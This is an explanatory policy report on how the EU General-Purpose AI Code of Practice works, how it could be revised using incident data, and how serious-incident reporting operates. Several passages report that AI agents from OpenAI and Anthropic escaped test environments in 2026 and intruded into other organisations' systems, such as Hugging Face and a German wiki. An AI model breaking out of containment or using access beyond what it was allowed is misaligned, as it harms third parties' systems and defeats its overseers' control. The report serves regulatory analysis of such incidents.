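# Revising codes of practice for general-purpose AI using incident and harm data

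## The EU Code of Practice and what it requires of providers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that describes how developers of AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published the text on 10 July 2025. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The longest of its three chapters applies only to the most capable models and concerns large-scale harm.

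The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the developers of these models, is to review the Code at least every two years. Records of real incidents have begun to accumulate. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Whether and how such records should change the Code depends partly on what it already requires companies to do with them.

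### Duties under the AI Act

A provider is a company or body that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The official text of Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

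The stricter rules depend on whether a model poses systemic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. One example is the risk that a model enables people with little expertise to attack power grids. Biased rankings from a small hiring model would not qualify, even if they seriously harmed applicants, because they do not depend on frontier capabilities.

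In practice, a computing threshold largely determines which models carry additional duties. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code explain that the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Article 55 then applies to the model. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises the additional duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents under Article 55(1)(c). The Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting, in *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), doesn't address that reporting duty because it covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. Model providers therefore have to look to the Code for the details.

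The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under Article 55. Their statement accompanies the full text on *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial site that one of the vice-chairs maintains. They also warned that the threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, since some estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. If the number of providers stays small, one company's reporting habits could largely determine any figures the AI Office collects.

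### What a signature gives a provider

The drafting took about a year and involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. Providers that sign the Code, called signatories, can cite their adherence to it when the AI Office checks whether they meet Articles 53 and 55.

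Article 53(4) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice only until a European harmonised standard is available. Only providers who follow such a standard receive a presumption of compliance, which obliges the authorities to assume that they comply until someone shows otherwise. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the Code, overstates the Code's legal effect by saying that signatories benefit from this presumption. The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the copyright chapter makes the same reservation about copyright law.

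The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which should reduce their paperwork and make their dealings with the regulator more predictable. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

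The Commission also maintains that the Code does not create new obligations or extend those in the Act. Revisions can therefore use new evidence to update the Code's account of what Articles 53 and 55 require in practice, but addressing a harm outside those articles would require a change in the law.

In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 21 names, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, a choice that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had announced the previous summer, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta publicly refused to sign on 18 July 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the large Chinese developers,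 are also absent from the list. The Code's procedures can therefore produce evidence about most of the leading Western models and very little about the rest. (The figure of more than 180 signatories in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

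According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaching the Act and giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in effect working meetings with the provider, and to use its formal powers if these dialogues fall short.

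Formal requests for information nevertheless followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about model security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

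The break-ins by AI agents were the first serious test of the new powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about them before the public learned of them, according to officials in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall view of how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially,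 it had only requested information so far.

The agents in these cases escaped during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover a model that is still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules to the test phase itself but will apply them once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example. If the companies challenge that interpretation and win, some of the most informative incidents of 2026 could fall outside the duties that the Code explains.

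Critics also question whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter in November which argues that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office does have outside help, including a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported.

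### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

Two short chapters apply to all signatories and spell out the duties in Article 53. The Transparency chapter contains one commitment, which is to document the model. Signatories can use a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers topics such as the model's design, training data, energy use and intended uses. They commit to keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, to give the AI Office what it formally requests, and to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, when companies that build on the model ask for information.

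Under the Copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy and assign people to carry it out. Their web crawlers must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and must follow machine-readable restrictions such as robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should not access. Signatories also take steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. Neither this chapter nor the Transparency chapter contains a procedure for learning from incidents, although the complaints could show where the copyright measures fail.

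### The Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter covers models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Most of them describe an assessment cycle that a signatory completes before releasing a model and repeats when circumstances change.

The cycle is based on the Framework, a standing document in which the signatory explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. The Framework sets out when during development the signatory will run quick tests, what levels of risk it will accept, and what safeguards each level requires. It also includes the signatory's forecasts of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The signatory must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business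 days of finalising it.

For each model, the signatory then identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory. Appendix 1.4 of the Code calls them the specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model helps someone carry out an attack with such weapons or materials, or contributes to an accident with them.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
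- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also search for other risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories consider a risk further only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

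A signatory has to analyse cyber offence even if no one has ever used its model in an attack. But it has to fully analyse harm to users' mental health only if it identifies that harm in its own search and concludes that it is systemic. A record of real incidents may prompt that conclusion.

The signatory then analyses the risk by gathering background information that does not depend on the particular model, testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a range or a verbal grade such as "moderate". Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that qualifies as safe or the signatory has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. After release, the signatory conducts post-market monitoring, gathering information about the model for as long as it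 remains on the market.

The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each specified risk, it must have defined measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The signatory must leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities or users bypass its safeguards. It may proceed with the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and repeat the assessment. Under the Code, each signatory sets and justifies its own tiers, so two signatories can accept different levels of risk.

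The Code covers mitigations under two commitments. Safety mitigations affect what the model does and who can use it. The Code's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised release. They must withstand at least non-government attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

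The signatory puts the results in a Model Report, which tells the AI Office what risks one model poses and why the signatory considers them acceptable. The report also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is unusually useful for learning from later incidents, because the company commits in advance to what would count against its reasoning. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, and the public sees at most a summary. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company submits an interim version first.

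The remaining commitments assign responsibility within the company, set rules for reporting serious incidents (Commitment 9) and govern record-keeping.

### Where incident data already enters the cycle

The Code distinguishes between serious incidents and near misses. A serious incident is an event that led to one of the grave harms listed in the Act, such as a death or the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an attacker used a model to break into a power company's control system and wrecked equipment that supplied a region, that would be a serious incident. A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the same attacker got into the control system but an engineer cut the connection before anything failed, that would be a near miss.

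Four measures bring such events into a signatory's own risk management. The table follows the wording in Zacherl's copy of the Code.

| Measure | Incident information | What the signatory does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Serious incidents or near misses, with its own or similar models, that suggest an unacceptable risk | Reassesses its Framework early, without waiting for the 12-month check |
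| 2.1 | Serious incidents, near misses and monitoring data on the model and similar models | Takes them into account when listing possible systemic risks |
| 3.1 | Past incident data and incident databases | Can use them as background for analysing a risk and designing tests |
| 7.6 | Serious incidents or near misses, with the model or a similar one, that materially undermine the case for accepting its risks | Repeats the full assessment and updates the Model Report |

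After the near miss at the power company, the provider would first ask under Measure 7.6 whether its Model Report had relied on an assumption that the attack disproved, such as that the model would refuse to help with intrusions into industrial systems. If so, it would have to assess the model again and send the AI Office an updated report, with a changelog explaining what had changed and why. Under Measure 1.3, the provider would also have to review its Framework, which sets out its general method, if the attack gave it reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework was no longer adequate or that staff had not followed it. The review covers both points and has to look 12 months ahead.

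Three of the four measures also count events involving similar models, so a near miss at one company can oblige another to reconsider its own Framework, provided the second company hears about it. The Code bases similarity on the public and private information available to the signatory, and the incident reports that companies send to the AI Office are confidential. Unless the AI Office passes on a warning, which Measure 2.1 allows for, competitors will mostly depend on the press, published research and public databases. Virkkunen's remark that the Commission itself learned of some cases from the press suggests that press coverage matters to the regulator too.

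The wording also gives companies considerable discretion. Measure 3.1 lists incident databases among possible methods, alongside literature reviews and expert interviews, so a signatory can choose others. An update under Measure 7.6 is due within "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days. If the company itself is changing the model, however, it must complete the update before the changed version goes on the market. Companies must also update reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The signatory makes the initial judgment about whether an incident has undermined its case, and the AI Office can question that judgment only if it knows about the incident.

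### Updating a company's documents and revising the Code

When a signatory updates its Framework or a Model Report, the Code does not change, and no other signatory has to make the same update. Revising the Code changes what the AI Office expects of every signatory.

The escapes from test environments show the difference. A company whose agent got out can isolate its tests more strictly and record the change in its Framework within days. The Code already lists sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, as a way to stop a model from copying out its own parameters. A revision could extend that passage to any test in which a model might reach outside systems. The case for this revision would be stronger if several companies had similar escapes despite following the current text, and if there were evidence that stricter isolation would have prevented them. If the escapes happened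 because a company neglected safeguards that the Code already describes, the AI Office could use its enforcement powers against that company and leave the text unchanged.

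## How the Code can be revised

The AI Office can start a revision of the Code but cannot impose the result. Companies that signed the Code have to sign again before a changed text applies to them. The AI Act gives little detail about the steps between the start of a revision and the new signatures. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a first review or a procedure for carrying one out.

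### Article 56 after the Digital Omnibus

Article 56 of the AI Act governs codes of practice for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, changed the article's sixth paragraph, which covers checking whether a code works. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes.

Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission and the AI Board must regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants achieve a code's objectives. The Commission must also assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy. In making that assessment, it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Board, which represents the member states, previously made the assessment jointly with the AI Office and now advises the Commission.

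The amendment also removed the Commission's power, under the old paragraph 6, to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that sets out how to apply an EU law) and give the code general validity across the Union. According to the recital on this change, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The removed power was the only tool in the paragraph that might have extended a revised Code to companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta.

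The Omnibus did not change the rest of Article 56. Under paragraph 8, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. The paragraph doesn't mention incidents. Paragraph 5 is more relevant to evidence, because under it the AI Office should aim to ensure that participants report regularly on what they have done and the outcomes, measured against key performance indicators where appropriate.

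A harmonised standard or common rules written by the Commission could also replace the Code. A harmonised standard would end providers' ability to rely on the Code. Paragraph 9 lets the Commission write common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate. The Commission found the Code adequate and did not need this power. Paragraph 9 was clearly written with the first version of the Code in mind, but it refers to the adequacy assessment in paragraph 6. If incidents later exposed a serious gap and the Commission reversed its assessment, it could therefore argue that it still had the power.

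### Grounds and timing

The European Commission's questions and answers give three grounds on which the AI Office may start a formal update of the Code: advances in the technology, a change in the risks, and experience of applying the Act. Incident data could support either of the last two grounds. Several similar escapes by AI models from test environments would suggest that the risks had changed. If signatories followed the Code's monitoring procedures and still learned of serious incidents from the press, that would be experience with the rules. The Commission has not said how much evidence either ground requires.

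A review is due at least every two years, so the first must take place by 10 July 2027, two years after publication. The Office also says that it "may propose a streamlined process" for reviews and updates. That wording was still on the page when the Commission last updated it on 20 July 2026. Neither that page nor the Commission's main page on the Code describes a procedure.

Some of the groundwork for a review may have begun without being described as such. In November 2026 the AI Office presented a survey of recent developments to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders that advises on the Act. Uuk reports that the survey covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board received a similar technology update two days later.

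In its latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asks how each company has changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. The answers would show which practices the companies found inadequate. If both had independently added the same safeguard, the AI Office could consider adding it to the Code.

### The indicators that the drafters dropped

An earlier version of the Code would have given reviewers more to measure. The second draft, published in December 2024, had three levels: commitments, measures that put each commitment into practice, and key performance indicators for checking whether a company had done so. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs who led the drafting called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments on them. They imagined linking the levels through if-then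 rules. If a model had a certain dangerous capability, the provider would adopt a certain safeguard, and an indicator would track it.

The proposed indicators included these:

- Independent assessors receive access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request.
- The provider has a written policy that lets assessors publish their findings after a 60-day notification period.
- The provider runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, with clear criteria for success.
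- The provider records whistleblowers' reports by type of concern, along with how long it took to respond and to act.

Most of the draft's indicators would have shown only that a policy or a record existed. A few would have produced numbers, such as response times, but none of these measured harm. The draft listed no indicators for serious incident reporting, though an obvious one would have been the number of days between a provider discovering an incident and reporting it to the AI Office. The chairs cautioned that such gaps reflected a lack of time, not a decision.

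The drafters also worried that companies would satisfy an indicator without achieving its purpose. They planned to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and expected the AI Office to review any indicators that companies could circumvent. For example, if the Code treated a low number of reported incidents as success, a company could improve its score by looking less carefully for incidents.

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, contained no indicators. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments" and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. They gave no further reason. The change was part of a wider effort to shorten the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the draft's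 structure as more streamlined. The number of commitments fell from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final text.

As a result, the Commission has no common set of figures for evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives, which it is legally required to do. It has to rely mainly on Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, and each company chooses many of the measurements in them. The second draft would also have committed signatories to use or help develop reporting templates, so that the AI Office could compare companies and analyse their data automatically. A revision could bring back indicators without changing the law, because Article 56 still provides for them.

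Both drafts also proposed keeping the Code current by having it refer to sources that change over time, including incident databases, risk registers and AI Office guidance. A provider would then have to keep up with new evidence even if nobody amended the Code. The optional incident databases in Measure 3.1 are an example. This approach reduces the need for revisions but leaves each provider to decide which incidents matter.

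### The chairs' proposal for regular and emergency updates

The second draft had no section on how to update the Code, but the chairs promised to add one. The third draft included it as Appendix 2 to the safety and security section. The appendix consisted of recommendations to the AI Office, since the drafters could not decide the procedure themselves.

Organisations that supported the appendix wanted different things from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the draft largely collected what companies were already doing or had promised to do. It thought the Code would help companies comply with the law but would do little to raise safety standards. It welcomed regular updates, including emergency ones, because they might strengthen the Code over time.

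Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing platform, supported regular updates for nearly the opposite reason. Its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, called them essential because companies could then concentrate on immediate problems without having to predict the technology years ahead. Hugging Face still objected to the draft's choice of systemic risks. Both positions support holding reviews, but they could easily conflict when a review has to decide whether a risk with few recorded incidents, such as loss of control, deserves more rules or fewer.

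The technology industry association techUK (2025) described the appendix as an acknowledgement that the Code would have to evolve, without endorsing or opposing it. It listed the removal of the indicators as a major change in the draft. After the final Code appeared, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, urged the Commission to commit to regular updates. It noted that research on evaluations and metrics was still under way and that good practice for post-market monitoring was developing. These methods would produce much of the evidence for a revision.

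The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter repeated their proposal in July 2025, in the statement on Zacherl's site. They wanted the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. It would have three parts:

- Regular reviews, for instance every two years, so that providers know when to expect changes. Independent experts and other stakeholders would contribute, but the process need not be as thorough as the original drafting.
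- Emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "only in very rare and exceptional cases".
- Continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops.

The Commission adopted the two-year interval but left open whether to add a lighter procedure. It has not publicly taken up emergency updates. In the same statement, the chairs proposed a technical foresight unit because they had seen that AI Office staff were always working to urgent deadlines and that following the frontier of AI was "nobody's job". Without staff to do that work, each review would probably have to start by reconstructing what had happened since the last one.

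### What happens to existing signatories

Under the preamble to the third draft of the Code, the AI Office could encourage updates, but signatories would still need to sign them. Similarly, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the final version, the Commission will share any updated text with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. An emergency update therefore can't take effect immediately for a company that wants time to consider it, unless the company has agreed in advance to accept such updates. Nothing in the Commission's published answers suggests that signatories have done so.

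The Commission doesn't explain what happens to a company that signed the 2025 text and declines to sign a new one. The company's position would probably depend on the adequacy assessment. The recital in the Omnibus says providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate. If the Commission approved the revised Code and kept its approval of the old one, two versions could exist side by side, each with its own signatories. If the Commission withdrew approval of the old version, a company that stayed with that version would lose the benefits of signing.

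Signatories can also withdraw at any time and show compliance in another way. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

These consequences limit what either side can insist on. Suppose that a revised Code required providers to isolate every test of a model that can attack computer systems, and that one signatory considered this too expensive. It could leave, but it would then have to convince the AI Office that its cheaper method was good enough, and the AI Office could compare that method with the revised Code. The company would find it harder to argue against a requirement backed by good incident data. The AI Office also has reason to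 avoid requirements that would make several of the 21 signatories leave, since it would then have to assess each company's alternative separately.

### Guidance as the faster route

The AI Office can issue guidance on how it reads the existing text without asking signatories to sign again. The Code leaves plenty of room for such guidance. Under its safety chapter, signatories should interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, partly so that the chapter stays relevant as AI develops. The AI Office could, for example, specify how many days count as "a reasonable amount of time" for updating a Model Report after an incident. It could not use guidance to require every provider to consult an incident database, which the Code leaves optional.

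Much of this work takes place in the Signatory Taskforce. The signatories set it up to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. Its rules of procedure and list of members are in a document called the Vademecum, which the European Commission links from its page on the Code. The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, and the AI Office published a report of the meeting on 3 August.

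At that meeting, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office discussed how data on the use of released models can inform risk assessment. It also said that companies should use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions. Companies use these clauses to justify a risk by arguing that their model adds little to the danger other models already pose. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* also reports that the meeting ended with an update on initiatives related to the Code and a discussion of how to organise future meetings.

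If several companies each argue that their model adds little to an existing danger, the total danger can keep growing while every company follows its own Framework. By narrowing this marginal-risk exception through guidance, the AI Office can make the Code considerably stricter in practice without changing its text. Digital Magazin also presents the copyright part of the meeting as new requirements, which is an overstatement. The duties to publish information about web crawlers and to let rightsholders receive automatic notifications have been in the Code since July 2025.

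The Commission has also used guidance in enforcement. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen said that it had sent companies guidelines on conducting external evaluations along with its requests for information. She explained in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the most advanced models had become so difficult to evaluate that evaluators needed a very high level of expertise and enough time. The requests went to Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Guidance sent this way can reach providers that never signed the Code, which a revision cannot do.

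A third form of guidance is the European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026. It examines Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The study interprets these terms using their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text, related law and their purpose. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist for providers.

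Incident data could inform the same kind of study. If investigations repeatedly found that staff had noticed a warning sign but nobody had the authority to stop a test, the AI Office could recommend under Commitment 8 that signatories name a person with that authority. Unlike a change to the text, the recommendation would not bind signatories. But the AI Office checks whether they adhere to the Code, so they have a practical reason to follow the Office's interpretation.

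The Taskforce process is faster, but it brings together the AI Office and the companies that have to follow the rules, whereas drafting the Code also involved researchers, civil society groups and rightsholders. People affected by an incident have no obvious place in the Taskforce's discussions, and outsiders learn about them mainly from published summaries. This hardly matters for a small clarification, but when an interpretation determines which risks a company may accept, a public review would give critics a better chance to challenge both the evidence and the conclusion.

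### The disinformation code as a precedent

The EU has already revised one voluntary technology code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, after finding that it could not measure the code's results. The chairs named that code among their influences in the European Commission's second draft of the general-purpose AI code. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising industry associations signed the disinformation code in October 2018. They promised to cut off advertising income for sites that spread disinformation, make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts, help users find reliable information, and support research. Each company reported on its own progress.

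In an assessment published in September 2020, the Commission credited the code with making platforms' policies more transparent, but found no adequate key performance indicators for judging whether those policies worked. Signatories had no common definitions and applied the code unevenly across platforms and countries, and researchers lacked the data to check signatories' statements. For instance, a platform could report removing a million fake accounts without anyone knowing how many remained or whether users were seeing less false information.

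After the Commission issued further guidance in 2021, 34 signatories presented a strengthened code in June 2022. It had 44 commitments and 128 measures, and it introduced two kinds of indicator. Service-level indicators measure what a company does under a commitment, such as how many posts it labels in each member state. Structural indicators measure the state of disinformation across platforms, such as how common it is and how many people engage with it. Using both improved on the 2018 code, because a company can do well on service-level indicators while the structural indicators get worse.

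TrustLab, a company that analyses online content, tested structural indicators on six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain and published the results in September 2023. It found disinformation easiest to find on Twitter, which had left the code by then. Outside researchers could still study Twitter, but it no longer had to produce the reports that the code required.

The new indicators and common template did not by themselves ensure that companies reported the data or that anyone could check it. *But Did They Really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) reviewed the reports that large platforms submitted under the strengthened code. It found that the platforms had complied only in part, and that gaps in the reports made it difficult to judge what the measures had achieved. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined reports for the first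 half of 2024 and also found limited transparency and too little independent verification.

In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed converting the code into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025. The code remained voluntary, but it became a benchmark for judging whether very large platforms meet their legal duty to reduce risks. Independent auditors now have to check the commitments those platforms have signed, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of the reports.

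The conversion of the disinformation code also gave companies a reason to reconsider their commitments. Before it took place, Google told the Commission that it would not commit to integrating fact-checking into its search engine and YouTube. Signatories of the disinformation code can choose individual commitments, but the AI Code lets providers opt out only of whole chapters, as xAI did. A provider that disliked a new incident indicator would therefore have to give up the benefits of the whole safety chapter to avoid it. The AI Office could also use the AI Act to demand much of the same information from a provider that left, whereas the Commission had no comparable powers over the platforms when it assessed the first disinformation code.

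The revised text came 21 months after the Commission's critical assessment. At that pace, a review of the AI Code that ended in July 2027 would lead to a revised version in April 2029.

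## Serious incident reports filed by providers

The most direct official evidence for a review of the Code should come from the serious incident reports that companies send the AI Office. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code sets a procedure and deadlines for doing so. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has said little about the reports it has received, and outsiders were the first to publicize several of the best-known incidents.

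### From discovery to the final report

A signatory first has to notice the incident. Measure 9.1, in Zacherl's copy of the Code, requires it to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The signatory must also make it easy for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report incidents to it or to the authorities.

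The signatory only has to consider the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5, which include watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that this method could have caught an incident in spring 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that the company must track and report as far as it knows them:

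1. when the incident began and ended;
2. what harm resulted and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material exists on the model's role;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed;
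9. patterns from post-market monitoring that probably relate to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The initial report needs to include only the first seven items. That is reasonable for a document due within days, but the two missing items matter most for revising the Code. Without the root cause, the AI Office can't tell whether a safeguard in the Code failed or the company never applied it.

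The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. The Act sets no deadline in days for model providers. For high-risk AI systems, it sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The Code uses the same three deadlines and adds one of five days for cybersecurity breaches.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Harm listed in the Act's definition? |
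|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. The reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets a later deadline. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that OpenAI said it learned of its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026. On that account, the five days began no earlier than 16 July, although the agents had already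 spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's systems.

Suppose an attacker uses a model to wreck a power company's equipment, and the provider learns of the model's role on 1 March 2027. The provider must file an initial report by 3 March. While the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks, so by 31 March and again by 28 April. If it resolves the incident on 15 May, its final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days, by 14 July, which is four days after the deadline for the first review of the Code.

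An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident. A signatory that takes a year to do so could take 14 months to submit its full root cause analysis, although it must include what it learns in its updates every four weeks.

The Code does not require providers to report near misses separately. Hennis counts three places where the Code mentions near misses, all in the measures on risk management. The ninth item in Measure 9.2 is a fourth, and the only one that includes near misses in an incident report. The AI Office receives that report only after a related serious incident has happened, but it may also learn of a near miss from an updated Model Report.

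Signatories must keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later, so reviewers in 2029 could still ask for records of incidents from 2026.

### The Commission's template

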